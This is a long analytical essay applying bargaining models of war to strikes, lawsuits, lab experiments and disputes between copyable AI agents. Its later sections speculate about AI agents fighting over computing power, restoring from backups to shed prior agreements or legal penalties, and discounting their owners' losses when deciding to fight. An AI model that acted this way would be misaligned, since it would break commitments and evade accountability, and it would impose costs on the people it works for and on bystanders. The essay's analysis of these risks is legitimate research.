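Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, treats a first-strike advantage as a hidden shift in power, because a side that chooses to talk gives its opponent the chance to attack first. A more familiar shift occurs when one side is growing stronger. The historian A. J. P. Taylor thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon argues that the declining side in such a war fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, whether or not it expects an attack later.

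A small example, which neither Fearon nor Powell uses, helps compare their conditions. Two sides, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow, and they care equally about both. They can commit to a deal for today but not for tomorrow. A war today gives the winner both prizes and has a one-time cost of c_A for A and c_B for B. A would win with probability p_1 today and a lower probability p_2 tomorrow.

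Fighting today is worth 2p_1 − c_A to A. To prevent this, B can offer A at most the whole of today's prize. If A can set the terms tomorrow, it will then get the most that B would concede, p_2 + c_B. So A fights today if

2p_1 − c_A > 1 + p_2 + c_B, or 2p_1 − p_2 − 1 > c_A + c_B.

With p_1 = 0.7 and p_2 = 0.3, the left-hand side is 0.1, so A attacks if W is below 0.1.

Now suppose that B, the rising side, sets the terms tomorrow. B will leave A with only its reservation level, p_2 − c_A. A fights today if

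2p_1 − c_A > 1 + p_2 − c_A, or 2p_1 − p_2 > 1.

The costs cancel out because A loses c_A today if it fights, and if it keeps the peace, B can use A's cost of fighting to extract the same amount from it tomorrow.

| Cost of fighting to each side | A's payoff from war today | A's best payoff from peace if A sets terms tomorrow | A's best payoff from peace if B sets terms tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
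| 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 0.02 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.28 |

If A will set the terms tomorrow, the fall in costs causes a war that the higher costs would have prevented. If B will set them, A attacks in both rows. A would hold back only if c_A were above 0.4, because war would then be worse for A than getting nothing tomorrow. If the two sides would share tomorrow's gains from peace equally, A attacks when W is below 0.2.

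Powell's general condition for war is that one side's power grows more from one period to the next than the two sides together would save by not fighting. He measures power by what a side could secure in a fight. In the example, B could secure 0.6 − c_B today and 0.7 − c_B tomorrow, so its power grows by 0.1. Peace saves c_A + c_B, so Powell's condition holds when 0.1 is greater than c_A + c_B. This is the same condition as in the case where A sets the terms, which is the most favorable case for peace. Baliga and Sjöström prove a similar result for disputes that never end. Once the shift in power is large enough compared with the costs, no way of negotiating day-to-day deals can keep a permanent peace.

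Fearon's condition looks different because his rising side makes all the demands. His dispute also goes on forever, and both sides value each period at a fraction δ of the one before. Let q_1 and q_2 be the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, and let c be the declining side's cost of fighting. The declining side attacks if

δq_2 − q_1 > c(1 − δ)².

If δ = 0.9, the cost counts for only a hundredth of its size. Most of it cancels for the same reason as in the example. A little remains because fighting now means incurring the cost now, whereas the rising side would extract the same amount a period later. Even that remainder is small compared with an endless series of prizes, because the cost is incurred only once.

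Powell thinks it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction d of all the prizes, including future ones, so fighting stays costly however patient the two sides are. He also lets the declining side make the offers. If that side is patient enough, it attacks when

(shift in the chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d.

A shift of more than 25 percentage points is enough to cause war if war destroys 20% of the prizes, but a shift of just over 2 points is enough if it destroys only 2%. If the rising side made the offers in this version, though, a patient rival would attack over any lasting shift, no matter how much war destroys. So the effect of low costs on preventive war depends heavily on how much bargaining power the declining side expects to keep.

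Sometimes a small payment would be enough to prevent the war. In the low-cost row of the table, if A sets the terms tomorrow, the best peace B can offer gives A 0.06 less than A expects from war. B expects 0.58 from war and 0.68 from peace, so it would pay A another 0.06 today if it had anything besides the prize to pay with. Baliga and Sjöström point out that borrowing the money may not be possible, because a side that can't commit to a peace deal can't commit to repaying a loan either.

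B could also give up some of its future strength. If B left A with a 36% chance of winning tomorrow instead of 30%, A would have no reason to attack. Fearon argues that rising states can gain from such restraint. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as an example.

Historical cases rarely isolate the effect of a power shift. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing army, which made them more willing to risk war. But they also seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Fearon concludes that the fear of decline probably led to war in combination with other causes, such as private information.

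### Concessions that make a rival stronger

A concession can shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because the Finns believed Stalin would use them to press for more. AI agents could face the same problem with computing power, since an agent that receives more of it may also become better at fighting.

Baliga and Sjöström call this Ethelred's trap, after the English king who tried to pay off Danish invaders. To adapt their model, suppose B has 20% of the available computing power, and its chance of winning a fight is 0.5 plus a fifth of its share, or 0.54 at present. B can't promise to stay peaceful after it receives more computing power.

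If fighting costs each side 0.1, B will attack unless A gives it more. Half of the total would satisfy B, because its chance of winning would then be 0.6 and a fight would be worth only the 0.5 it already had. A would let B have up to 0.64 rather than fight now, so a deal is possible. If fighting costs each side 0.02, B won't stay peaceful with less than 0.6, but A would rather fight now than let B have more than 0.56, so no single transfer can satisfy both.

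Smaller concessions may avoid the trap. Fearon later showed that a series of them can keep the peace if strength rises smoothly with resources and each side can at least keep a short-term deal. A hands over one slice at a time, and B waits for the next slice instead of attacking. This can fail if one slice brings a sudden jump in strength, as control of a mountain pass might. In Powell's version of the model, war between patient sides is certain only if the jump is at least d/(1 − d), the same threshold as in his condition for preventive war.

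### Stakes that come in large pieces

When a prize can't be divided finely, Fearon remarks, "small costs for fighting and bad luck" may lead to a rational war.

He gives no formula for this, but a simple one follows if the range is equally likely to lie anywhere. If the feasible settlements are spaced Δ apart, the distance from the bottom of the range up to the next feasible settlement is equally likely to be anything between 0 and Δ. That settlement falls inside the range if the distance is at most W, so the chance of a deal is W/Δ, or 1 if W is larger than Δ.

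| Spacing of settlements (Δ) | W = 0.4 | W = 0.1 | W = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% | 16% |
| 1 (all or nothing) | 40% | 10% | 4% |

The bottom row describes a single object that must go entirely to one side. When fighting costs each side 0.2, a side will give up the object peacefully if its chance of winning a fight is below 20%. When fighting costs 0.02, that chance has to be below 2%. In this simple model, low costs make a deal less likely even when neither side has private information or breaks a promise.

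Fearon doubts that indivisible stakes are a common problem in practice, because the sides can usually make a stake more divisible. Most disputes involve several issues, so a side that gives way on one can gain on another. The sides can also use money, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Where only two outcomes are possible, the sides could alternate between them or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts. But such solutions aren't always acceptable. The immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and Fearon supposes that nobody proposed alternating between the two candidates.

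AI agents might object less to unusual arrangements like these. Two agents that disagree about a successor's instructions could each train their own version, or pick one at random. But a lottery faces other obstacles besides pride and custom.

Powell shows that two sides can always design a lottery that both prefer to a fight. The lottery gives each side the same chance of winning the object as a war would, without the costs of fighting. This works even for agents that like risk. Two such agents may find no division good enough, yet both would prefer a fair coin toss to a fight at even odds. But the loser of the toss has nothing and can still fight for the object. If the object is worth 1 and the odds are even, a fight is worth 0.3 to the loser if it costs 0.2, and 0.48 if it costs 0.02. The loser would accept the result voluntarily only if fighting cost it at least 0.5.

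Powell regards indivisible stakes as another commitment problem, because the loser of a lottery for the stake might fight anyway. He compares the lottery to arbitration, which saves both parties the expense of a trial but is of little use if the loser can still go to court. Low fighting costs increase what the loser gains by breaking its word, so an enforcer has to threaten a larger penalty. Buying out the other side can have the same problem, because the seller could take the money and then attack. Paying in installments that stop if a fight begins would give the seller a reason to keep the peace.

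### Preventive war over advanced AI

Recent writing on advanced AI and war is mostly about large shifts in power, not low costs. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what might happen if the United States seemed likely to develop AI that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks well before its rivals. Other governments might fear for their survival and attack first. Patell and Guest draw on Powell to explain why American promises made now might not reassure those governments. A penalty for breaking a promise could look severe today but trivial once AI had made the United States far richer and stronger. The country's leaders might also change, or want different things once they had that much power.

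A large enough shift in power could lead a state to attack even when war would be enormously destructive, as it would be between nuclear powers. By Powell's formula, a patient side with an even chance of winning today and no chance tomorrow would attack unless war destroyed at least a third of what was at stake. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself for a similar reason. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, trying to get it first raises the risk of a great-power war.

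*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes differing views on where the main dangers lie. In one chapter, Fearon doubts that AI will shift military power enough to overcome the protection that nuclear weapons give. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. A state facing much better missile defenses could, for instance, smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. Fearon therefore sees little reason to attack a country just because it may reach advanced AI first. In another chapter, Karl Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe, so a state might attack to prevent a shift that was never going to happen.

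Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge preventive war to be unlikely. They think a state is more likely to start one to keep its own monopoly on advanced AI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. This fits the theory, since a state with a monopoly has the most power to lose when others catch up.

Disputes between copyable agents could combine rapid shifts in power with fights that do little damage. An agent that can run more copies as soon as it gets more computing power might grow much faster than any army, and if a fight would destroy little, its rival might attack over a small expected shift in power. But these agents could perhaps transfer computing power quickly enough to keep their strength balanced, or make their promises more believable by letting each other inspect copies, and states have no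 close equivalent to either remedy.

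## Do human negotiations fail more often when failure is cheap?

Strikes, lawsuits and laboratory games are better tests of the bargaining model than wars, which are rare and whose losses nobody can vary. In each, two sides can share something or lose part of it by failing to agree, and researchers can sometimes measure or set the size of the loss. People seem to fail to agree more often when they lose less by it, but several studies found no such effect.

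### Strikes

A strike costs workers their wages and the firm its output, and the two sides could usually have signed the final contract before the strike began. In 1980, Melvin Reder and George Neumann, and separately John Kennan, proposed what economists call the joint-cost theory. It predicts that strikes are rarer when they cost the two sides more in total, however the cost is divided.

Hutchens, Lipsky and Stern explain Reder and Neumann's reasoning in *Unemployment Insurance and Strikes* (1992). An employer and a union that meet every few years can agree on rules for negotiating. Many city fire departments and firefighters' unions, for example, accept that firefighters will get the same raise as the police. Such rules take effort to work out, so detailed ones are worth having only if strikes would be expensive. If one side would bear most of the cost of a strike, it will make concessions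 to get these rules.

Parties with little to lose from a fight have little reason to agree in advance on how to settle. This is a second reason to expect more fights when costs are low, separate from the one in the bargaining model, where high costs help because they leave room for error.

Some US states pay unemployment benefits during strikes, which offers a way to test the joint-cost theory. The benefits make it easier to strike, but an employer who knows this might offer better terms, so they won't necessarily cause more strikes. According to the theory, the effect depends on who pays for the benefits. If the employer's taxes rise by a dollar for every dollar its strikers receive, the benefits only move the cost from the strikers to the employer, and strikes should be no more common.

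In practice, outsiders paid part of the bill. In the mid-1970s, a California firm with 4% of its workforce on unemployment benefits paid about 62 cents in extra tax for each additional dollar of benefits. The benefits were also free of federal income tax until 1979, so $100 in benefits was worth as much as $125 in wages to a worker taxed at 20%. If the employer paid $62 of that $125, the other $63 was a public subsidy to the strike.

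Hutchens and colleagues compared strikes in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1960 to 1974, concentrating on two rules about who could collect benefits. Under one, strikers could collect if their employer kept operating at close to normal levels. Under the other, "innocent bystanders" could collect if they lost their jobs because of a dispute they had no part in. In states with either rule, a 1% rise in the maximum benefit went with about 0.5% more strikes.

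The result holds when each state is compared only with itself over time, so permanent differences between states can't explain it. In six states that had neither rule at any point in the period, the size of the benefit made little difference, as the theory predicts. In the 27 states where the subsidy itself could be estimated, it predicted strikes better than the maximum benefit did.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. The two rules tend to occur together, so we can't tell from the data which one matters, and the bystander rule doesn't pay strikers. In the 1970 data, simply having the rule that pays strikers made no statistically significant difference. States may also have raised benefits when unions were becoming stronger for other reasons.

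*How Asymmetrically Increasing Joint Strike Costs Need Not Lead to Fewer Strikes* (Pantsios and Polachek, 2017) reviews other, less direct tests and finds a mixed record. Kennan's 1980 study of unemployment insurance rules in New York and Rhode Island gave some support to the idea that strikes last longer when benefits are more generous. Reder and Neumann studied US manufacturing from 1953 to 1973. They had no direct measure of what strikes cost, so they used industry statistics as substitutes. Firms whose stocks of finished goods vary a lot can presumably build up supplies before a strike and catch up afterwards, which makes a strike cheaper, and industries of this kind did have more strikes. Strikes were rarer where relative wages were high, which Reder and Neumann took as a sign that lost work was worth more. Strikes were also rarer where shipments varied more, which they also treated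 as a sign of high strike costs, but that result wasn't always statistically significant.

*Accounting for strikes*, a study of 90 British manufacturing industries between 1983 and 1988, found some support for the view that strikes declined because they had become more expensive. Studies of Canadian manufacturing gave this view less support. Cousineau and Lacroix found no significant link between strikes and a measure of costs based on inventories. Maki and Ahmed each measured costs by lost output. Maki found only a weak link, and Ahmed found none.

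Studies disagree about how unemployment affects strikes. Workers on strike find it harder to get temporary jobs when unemployment is high, so striking costs them more. *The Determinants of U.S. Labor Disputes* (Cramton and Tracy, 1994) examined US contract negotiations from 1970 to 1989 and found more strikes when unemployment was low, as this reasoning suggests. Ingram, Metcalf and Wadsworth found the opposite in Britain. One problem is that unemployment also affects the employer's costs. *The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* (1995) examined more than 300 major US strikes and found that employers were less likely to hire replacements when labor was scarce. High unemployment therefore makes a strike more expensive for workers but cheaper for the firm, so its effect on their combined cost is unclear.

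The link between strikes and the business cycle is harder for the theory to explain. Strikes are generally more common in good times, when a firm has more sales to lose. But the profits the two sides are arguing over also rise then. The bargaining model's prediction depends on the cost of a strike as a fraction of those profits, and that fraction could rise or fall.

Pantsios and Polachek argue that the joint-cost theory fails when only one side's costs change. If strikes become more expensive for the union alone, the union concedes more readily, so the firm has more to gain by holding out. Strikes become more common if the firm's resistance grows faster than the union's willingness to concede. The bargaining model gave a similar result when A made the demands and only B's highest possible cost rose.

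Strike counts can also miss cheaper kinds of dispute. In Cramton and Tracy's model, a union that rejects an offer can either strike or keep working under the expired contract while talks continue. If strikes become more costly, there might therefore be fewer of them without agreement coming any sooner.

### Lawsuits

A lawsuit fits the bargaining model closely. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and has an even chance of winning, and a trial would cost each side $5,000. The plaintiff expects to gain $45,000 from a trial, and the defendant expects to lose $55,000. Both would prefer any settlement between those figures to a trial, so the settlement range is as wide as their combined trial costs, $10,000.

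Bebchuk (1984), in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*, explains how a plaintiff and a defendant can still end up in court when one side knows more about the likely result. For example, the defendant may know whether it was careless, while the plaintiff has to guess. The plaintiff makes a single settlement demand, which the defendant pays if its case is weak and refuses if its case is strong, sending the dispute to trial.

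This is the same gamble as a take-it-or-leave-it demand when the odds of winning are uncertain, so the earlier formula applies. If the plaintiff knows only that its chance of winning is between 40% and 60%, with every value equally likely, the chance of a trial is 50%. If the claim doubles to $200,000 and trial costs stay the same, the chance of a trial rises to 75%.

Rules about who pays can have the same effect. Suppose the loser has to pay both sides' costs. The total cost is still $10,000, but the difference between winning and losing grows from $100,000 to $110,000. In the original example, this larger difference raises the chance of a trial from 50% to about 55%.

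The prediction also holds in a model where both sides have private information. *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Friedman and Wittman, 2003) models a lawsuit in which each party has its own information about the likely judgment. Trials are again less likely when they cost more or when the range of possible judgments is smaller. Some cases go to trial even though the defendant's information points to a larger award than the plaintiff's does. The two sides would settle easily if they shared their information, but they can fail to settle because each bargains for a better deal.

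These predictions are hard to test with court records. Parties spend more on cases that are worth more, so costs and stakes tend to rise together. Cheaper trials may also attract claims that would otherwise not be filed, and if many of those settle, the settlement rate could rise even though trials have become more common. For lawsuits, the claim that lower costs of failure cause more negotiations to fail therefore rests here on theory, not on measured failure rates.

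### Bargaining in the laboratory

An experimenter can set the cost of disagreement directly. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had pairs of people bargain over a sum of money that shrank each time they failed to agree. Both players had complete information, so if they were fully rational they should have agreed at once, however fast the money shrank. But disagreements were frequent and did not disappear with practice. Sopher found some support for the joint-cost theory, but the results also show that people can fail to reach a deal even when neither side has private information.

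People may fail to agree partly because they have different ideas about fairness. *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information* (Camerer, Nave and Smith, 2019) describes earlier experiments in which Alvin Roth and others had pairs of people divide points that were worth more money to one player than to the other. Between 10% and 20% of the pairs failed to agree, although theory predicted that none would. Often one player wanted to split the points equally and the other wanted to split the money equally, each favoring the rule that paid them more.

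Camerer and colleagues' own experiment varied how much the players would lose if they failed to agree. They recruited 110 people at two California universities, and each played 120 rounds with changing partners. In each round, a pair had ten seconds to divide a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $6, with each amount equally likely. Only one player knew the amount. The players bargained by moving markers on a screen, and if the markers didn't match in time, both got nothing, so the pair lost the whole sum.

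| Amount to divide | Failure rate | Predicted if players avoid waste where possible | Predicted if players always split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 58% | 60% | 71% |
| $2 | 52% | 40% | 57% |
| $3 | 46% | 20% | 43% |
| $4 | 31% | 0% | 29% |
| $5 | 27% | 0% | 14% |
| $6 | 19% | 0% | 0% |

Failure was three times as common when there was $1 to lose as when there was $6. The theory predicts this pattern because the informed player has a reason to pretend that the amount is small. Suppose there is $2 to divide and the players split the claimed amount equally. The informed player would get $1 by being honest, but could claim that there is only $1, give the uninformed player 50 cents and keep $1.50. Lying stops being tempting only if claims of $1 lead to a deal at most two-thirds as often as claims of $2. Because the uninformed player can't tell whether a claim of $1 is true, honest players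 who have only $1 to divide also fail to reach deals.

The predictions are only roughly right. Each extra dollar raised the chance of a deal by about 8 to 10 percentage points, while the two versions of the theory predicted 14 and 20. Almost a fifth of the $6 rounds failed, though the theory predicted that none would.

The short time limit may also have contributed, since players had only ten seconds to bargain and more than half of the deals came in the last two seconds. Large opening demands may have played a part too. An uninformed player who opened by demanding an extra dollar was about five percentage points less likely to reach a deal, and a large demand is hardest to meet when there is little to divide. Players may also have cared less about small sums. They were paid their winnings from a random 15% of the rounds, so a round with $1 at stake was worth about 15 cents to the pair on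 average.

The results support Fey and Ramsay's theorem about low-cost and high-cost versions of one side, but they don't show what would happen if all costs fell and both sides knew it. The uninformed player never knew whether a failure would cost $1 or $6. If everybody knew that the amounts ran from 10 cents to 60 cents instead, the theory would predict the same six failure rates, because it depends only on the relative sizes of the possible amounts.

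It is easier to see why relative amounts matter when only two amounts are possible. In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991) had pairs of players bargain over an amount of money that only one of them knew. The other knew only the probabilities. With two possible amounts, the theory allows for failures if the smaller amount divided by the larger is less than the probability of the larger. If $1 and $4 are equally likely, the ratio is 0.25, which is below 0.5, so it can make sense for the uninformed player to hold out for a share of the $4 and risk losing the deal when there is only $1. If the amounts are $3 and $4, the ratio is 0.75, and holding out puts too much at risk. Forsythe and colleagues found that this condition was very helpful in explaining when disagreements occurred. They also found that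 people differed greatly in how generous they were and how they felt about risk.

Failure rates also depend on how people bargain. Camerer and colleagues report that in experiments where both sides had private information, pairs who could talk face to face or exchange messages failed to agree less often than theory predicted. When players could make only one offer, failures were more common and the theory's main predictions held up well. The take-it-or-leave-it formulas may therefore overstate how often people would fail to agree if they could talk freely.

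### Experiments on war

Quek (2013), in *Rationalist Causes of War*, tested private information and broken promises in the same experiment. Seventy Harvard students played countries bargaining over ten points, each worth 50 cents if the computer later picked that round for payment. In the first stage, the countries were equally strong, and a war gave each five points minus a cost of two, leaving three. If they avoided war, country A became stronger, and a war in the second stage would leave A with five points and B with one.

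In half of the first ten rounds, a rule that Quek calls enforcement held A to its first-stage demand. In the other half, A could change its demand after becoming stronger. Without enforcement, a rational B would expect to get about one point, so it should fight immediately for three. Quek also told some players what a war would cost their opponent, and told the rest only that it would cost between zero and four points.

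| | Opponent's cost known | Opponent's cost hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A must keep to its first demand | 17% of games ended in war | 23% |
| A can change its demand | 63% | 55% |

War was much less common with enforcement. Halfway through the ten rounds, Quek switched which group had enforcement. The share of games that ended in war rose from 22% to 67% in the group that lost it and fell from 63% to 25% in the group that gained it. When A was free to change its demand, it broke its earlier agreement 93% of the time. Most of the wars without enforcement came in the first stage, before A had grown stronger, which suggests that players in B's role expected A to break the agreement.

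Hiding the opponent's cost made no significant difference, but the design made a difference unlikely. Quek told players that costs would vary, but every player actually had a cost of two. If A has to keep to its demand and believes that B's cost could be anything from zero to four, A does best by demanding six or seven points, either of which earns an average of 5.4. B would reject a demand for seven if its cost were zero or one, but its cost was always two. At that cost, B can get three points from a war, so it would accept a demand for six and be indifferent to a demand for seven. The high demands that private information encourages therefore carried little risk. Quek used the same cost for everyone to keep the comparison clean, but this makes the null result weak evidence against the theory.

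The cost of war never varied either. Quek suggests testing costs of zero or one in later experiments. Without enforcement, a lower cost would probably have changed little, because B's cost cancels out when the rising side sets the terms. With enforcement, a peaceful deal would still be available in theory if both players knew the cost had fallen, but inexperienced players might not find it. In the first three rounds with enforcement, most failures came after A had offered B exactly the three points B could get by fighting. By rounds 8 to 10, the average rate of war with enforcement had fallen to 6%.

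An experiment by Michael McBride and Stergios Skaperdas comes closer to varying the relative cost of fighting. According to Quek, the winner of an early conflict in their game received extra payoffs in every later round, and players fought more when the game was more likely to continue. A longer future makes victory worth more, so the one-time cost of fighting is smaller relative to the stakes. But a longer future can also make promises harder to trust, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

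Quek adds a historical case in which fighting was very costly. After the United States cut off Japan's oil in August 1941, Japanese leaders expected their relative power to decline quickly, and records of their policy meetings show that they soon moved toward war with the United States. Quek chose the case for its sudden shock, so it can show that fear of decline can push a government toward war, but not how often this happens.

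### Uncertainty about strength or about costs?

Strikes mostly resemble the case where one side is uncertain about the other's costs. A union may not know how much a strike would hurt the firm, and unemployment benefits lower the workers' own costs while the union learns nothing new about the firm's. In the bargaining model, this makes a breakdown more likely, which fits what Hutchens and colleagues found. It is less certain that private information causes strikes. If firms hold out to prove that they can't afford a raise, long strikes should end in lower wages, but *Strikes and Wages*, a 1990 study by the economist David Card, found no systematic relation between strike length and wages.

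Camerer and colleagues' hidden sums also resemble uncertainty about costs. A player who knows there is $6 to divide is like a side that would lose a lot by fighting, because both could concede more than their opponent can see. The standard lawsuit instead resembles uncertainty about strength, because the parties disagree about who would win.

| Setting | What one side doesn't know | Which case it resembles | How the cost of failure varied |
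|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes (Hutchens and colleagues) | How much a strike would hurt the firm | Costs | Public benefits lowered the workers' costs |
| Lawsuits (Bebchuk) | Who is likely to win in court | Strength | In the model only |
| Shrinking sums (Sopher) | Nothing | Neither | By how fast the money shrank |
| Hidden sums (Camerer and colleagues) | How much there is to divide | Costs | From $1 to $6, known to one player |
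| War game (Quek) | What war would cost the opponent | Costs, along with a shift in power | It stayed at two points out of ten |

The measured failure rates come from the rows about costs, where the model predicts that a proportional fall in everyone's costs would change nothing. The larger danger for copyable agents is in the lawsuit row, where the cost of fighting falls but each side remains just as unsure who would win.

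## Which costs of fighting would backups and copies remove?

A backup can remove one large cost of fighting, the permanent loss of the agent. It can't repair wrecked chips or bring back customers, and an agent with many copies faces some costs that a single agent doesn't. Economists and philosophers have written about copying, death and war among digital minds since at least 1994, but most of that work doesn't use the bargaining model, and the calculations below don't come from it.

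### The agent and its recent work

In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", computer models of individual human brains that behave as the original people would. He noted that an upload soldier with a recent backup needn't fear death. If the soldier died in battle, its commander would lose a body and a brain but keep the soldier's experience and skills.

A backup preserves only what existed when the agent made it. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) describes Shriya, an AI person who dies in a parachuting accident and comes back a week later from a five-month-old backup. She has lost five months of memories and will have to retake her knitting course. If her last backup dated from when she was five years old, the loss would be much closer to an ordinary death. Schwitzgebel therefore asks whether death would become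 a matter of degree, and suggests that Shriya may have been so willing to jump because she had a backup.

An agent that saves its state more often loses less work when it is attacked. If the attack comes at a random moment, the agent loses an average of six months of work with yearly backups and half an hour with hourly backups.

Restoring an agent can also undo its promises. The original Shriya might have agreed in July to give some lectures, but the restored Shriya would not remember agreeing. Schwitzgebel thinks she should perhaps keep the promise if the backup is five months old, but maybe not if it is five years old. Similarly, if an agent makes a peace agreement and then loses a fight with a third party, its rival may face a restored version that never made the agreement. An agent might even restore itself on purpose to escape an agreement. Backups could therefore make commitment problems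 worse unless both sides treat a restored agent as bound by what its predecessor agreed to.

### Chips, customers and penalties

A restored agent needs a machine to run on. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* considers a prediction from Hanson's later book *The Age of Em*, that uploads might all live in a few giant cities. A few big bombs could then knock out the entire population. Backups stored elsewhere would survive, but they couldn't run until somebody built new hardware, and an agent with work to do would lose any years it spent in storage.

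Copying doesn't replace trade lost to fighting either. Hanson observes that violence is more common between groups that live apart than between groups with many ties, and recommends letting uploads work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. In the bargaining model, these ties raise the cost of fighting for both sides. A large family of copies that supplied all its own needs would have fewer ties to others, and so less to lose from fighting.

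Legal penalties are another cost, and restoring an agent might let it avoid them. Schwitzgebel asks whether the restored Shriya should go to prison for a crime that her predecessor committed after the backup and that she can't remember. If the answer is no, an agent could start a fight, lose it and come back with a clean record. Hanson mentions a possible remedy: holding all copies responsible for what any one of them does. If fines were the usual punishment, a family of copies could insure itself against its members' actions.

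### Costs that grow with the number of copies

A rival that captures a copy can put it to work. In Hanson's scenario, if pirates steal a single copy of an upload, millions of illicit copies might end up working as slaves. He therefore expects uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security, and suggests that they might keep their brains in "skulls" that self-destruct when someone breaks in.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, see the same danger for states. If a state's wealth consists largely of the skills and knowledge in its digital minds, one act of piracy could take much of it. A captor could also study a stolen copy for weaknesses, or run it repeatedly to learn the worst deal the agent would accept.

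Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculate how well backups protect an agent. If each copy has an independent probability μ of being destroyed in some period, the chance of losing all N copies is μ^N. With μ = 0.1 and five copies, that is one in 100,000. An agent that replaces lost copies quickly could have some chance of surviving forever, and its number of copies would need to grow only with the logarithm of time. The risks to the copies may not be independent, though, because any weakness a captor finds in one copy is likely to be in all the others.

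The calculation assumes that the risks to each copy are independent. Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to come from "common-mode risks", which affect all copies identically. If there is a 1% chance that an attacker finds a flaw that disables every copy, the agent's risk of extinction is at least 1%, however many copies it has. Some of these risks come from the backup system itself, which might fail to detect that a copy is gone or replace it with a faulty one. Large collections of backups might also attract attackers.

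In an online essay about war between AI systems, the pseudonymous A. Nobody speculates that an attacker would wait until it could reach every restoration point at once. If so, backups would deter many small attacks but wouldn't make the attacks that still took place less damaging.

In a hypothetical example, an agent is in a dispute over $100,000 of computing time. Training a replacement from scratch would cost $40,000, while restoring a backup and redoing the lost work would cost $1,000. Each working copy earns its owner $20,000, and a fight has a 0.1% chance of exposing a flaw that makes every copy worthless.

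| Cost of fighting | One agent, no backup | One agent with a backup | 1,000 working copies and a backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing the agent and its work | $40,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Destroyed chips and power supply | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Lost trade | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Risk to all working copies | $20 | $20 | $20,000 |
| Total as a fraction of the stakes | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

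The backup cuts the cost of fighting by about 70%, but lost hardware and trade keep it well above zero. Running 1,000 copies then more than doubles the remaining cost, because a small risk now applies to a business 200 times as large as the prize. An agent used worldwide may therefore have good reason to avoid a minor fight if the fight could expose something its copies share.

### Losses that fall on human owners

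Most of the costs in the table would fall on whoever owns the chips and the business. Whether these costs make a deal easier depends on who decides to fight. Suppose two companies' agents dispute some computing time, and a fight would cost each company 0.2 of what is at stake. If the companies do the bargaining, the range of deals that both prefer to fighting is 0.4 wide. If the agents do it, and each counts only 0.02 of what is at stake as its own loss, they will bargain as if the range were 0.04 wide.

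In that case, the agents' indifference to the company's losses narrows the range of deals, and copying contributes little. A company can widen the range again by deciding for itself when to fight, or by training its agent to count the company's losses in full. But some losses may fall on customers or bystanders rather than the company.

Machines could spare governments losses that once restrained them. Defense Priorities' *Rise of the AI Soldiers* (2026) suggests that the prospect of few human casualties may alone make governments more willing to take risks in war.

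### Surviving a fight and not minding the end

Suppose an attack is about to destroy one instance of an agent, and an identical backup will take over. Whether the instance has anything to lose depends on what it cares about.

Philosophers disagree about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds a functionally identical copy elsewhere. In a survey cited by Shulman (2010) in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, more than a third thought or leaned toward thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. An agent that held the second view would have its whole life to lose in a fight, however good its backups were. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, makes this point against Hanson, who doesn't expect copies to resist being "ended". The reviewer thinks their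 resistance could be a large source of conflict.

An agent can also value its own life and still accept losing it. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die for her country might do so a hundred million times, as long as other copies could take up her projects and commitments. But such an agent needs a copy to survive, or at least a successor with the same aims. If all its copies are destroyed and nobody else will finish its work, it loses everything it would have achieved.

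Hanson and Shulman both expect competition to favor minds that accept deletion. Hanson imagines an upload deciding whether to make a copy that might earn a great deal but will probably run out of money and be shut down. Some uploads would refuse because they dread that kind of death. Others would think it no worse than forgetting a party because they had drunk too much, and over many generations of copying, these uploads would come to own more of the wealth. Shulman adds that employers could save a worker's state at its most productive, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterward. These arguments concern emulated humans in a competitive market, whereas the attitudes of today's AI agents come from their training, and researchers can measure them.

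Shulman applies the idea to a war between two powers with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other with a surprise attack, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. Ordinary people would each face a 90% chance of death. For a "superorganism", Shulman's term for a group of related emulations that will sacrifice themselves for shared aims, these losses would be no worse than everyday deletion, because the survivors could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and replace the lost members.

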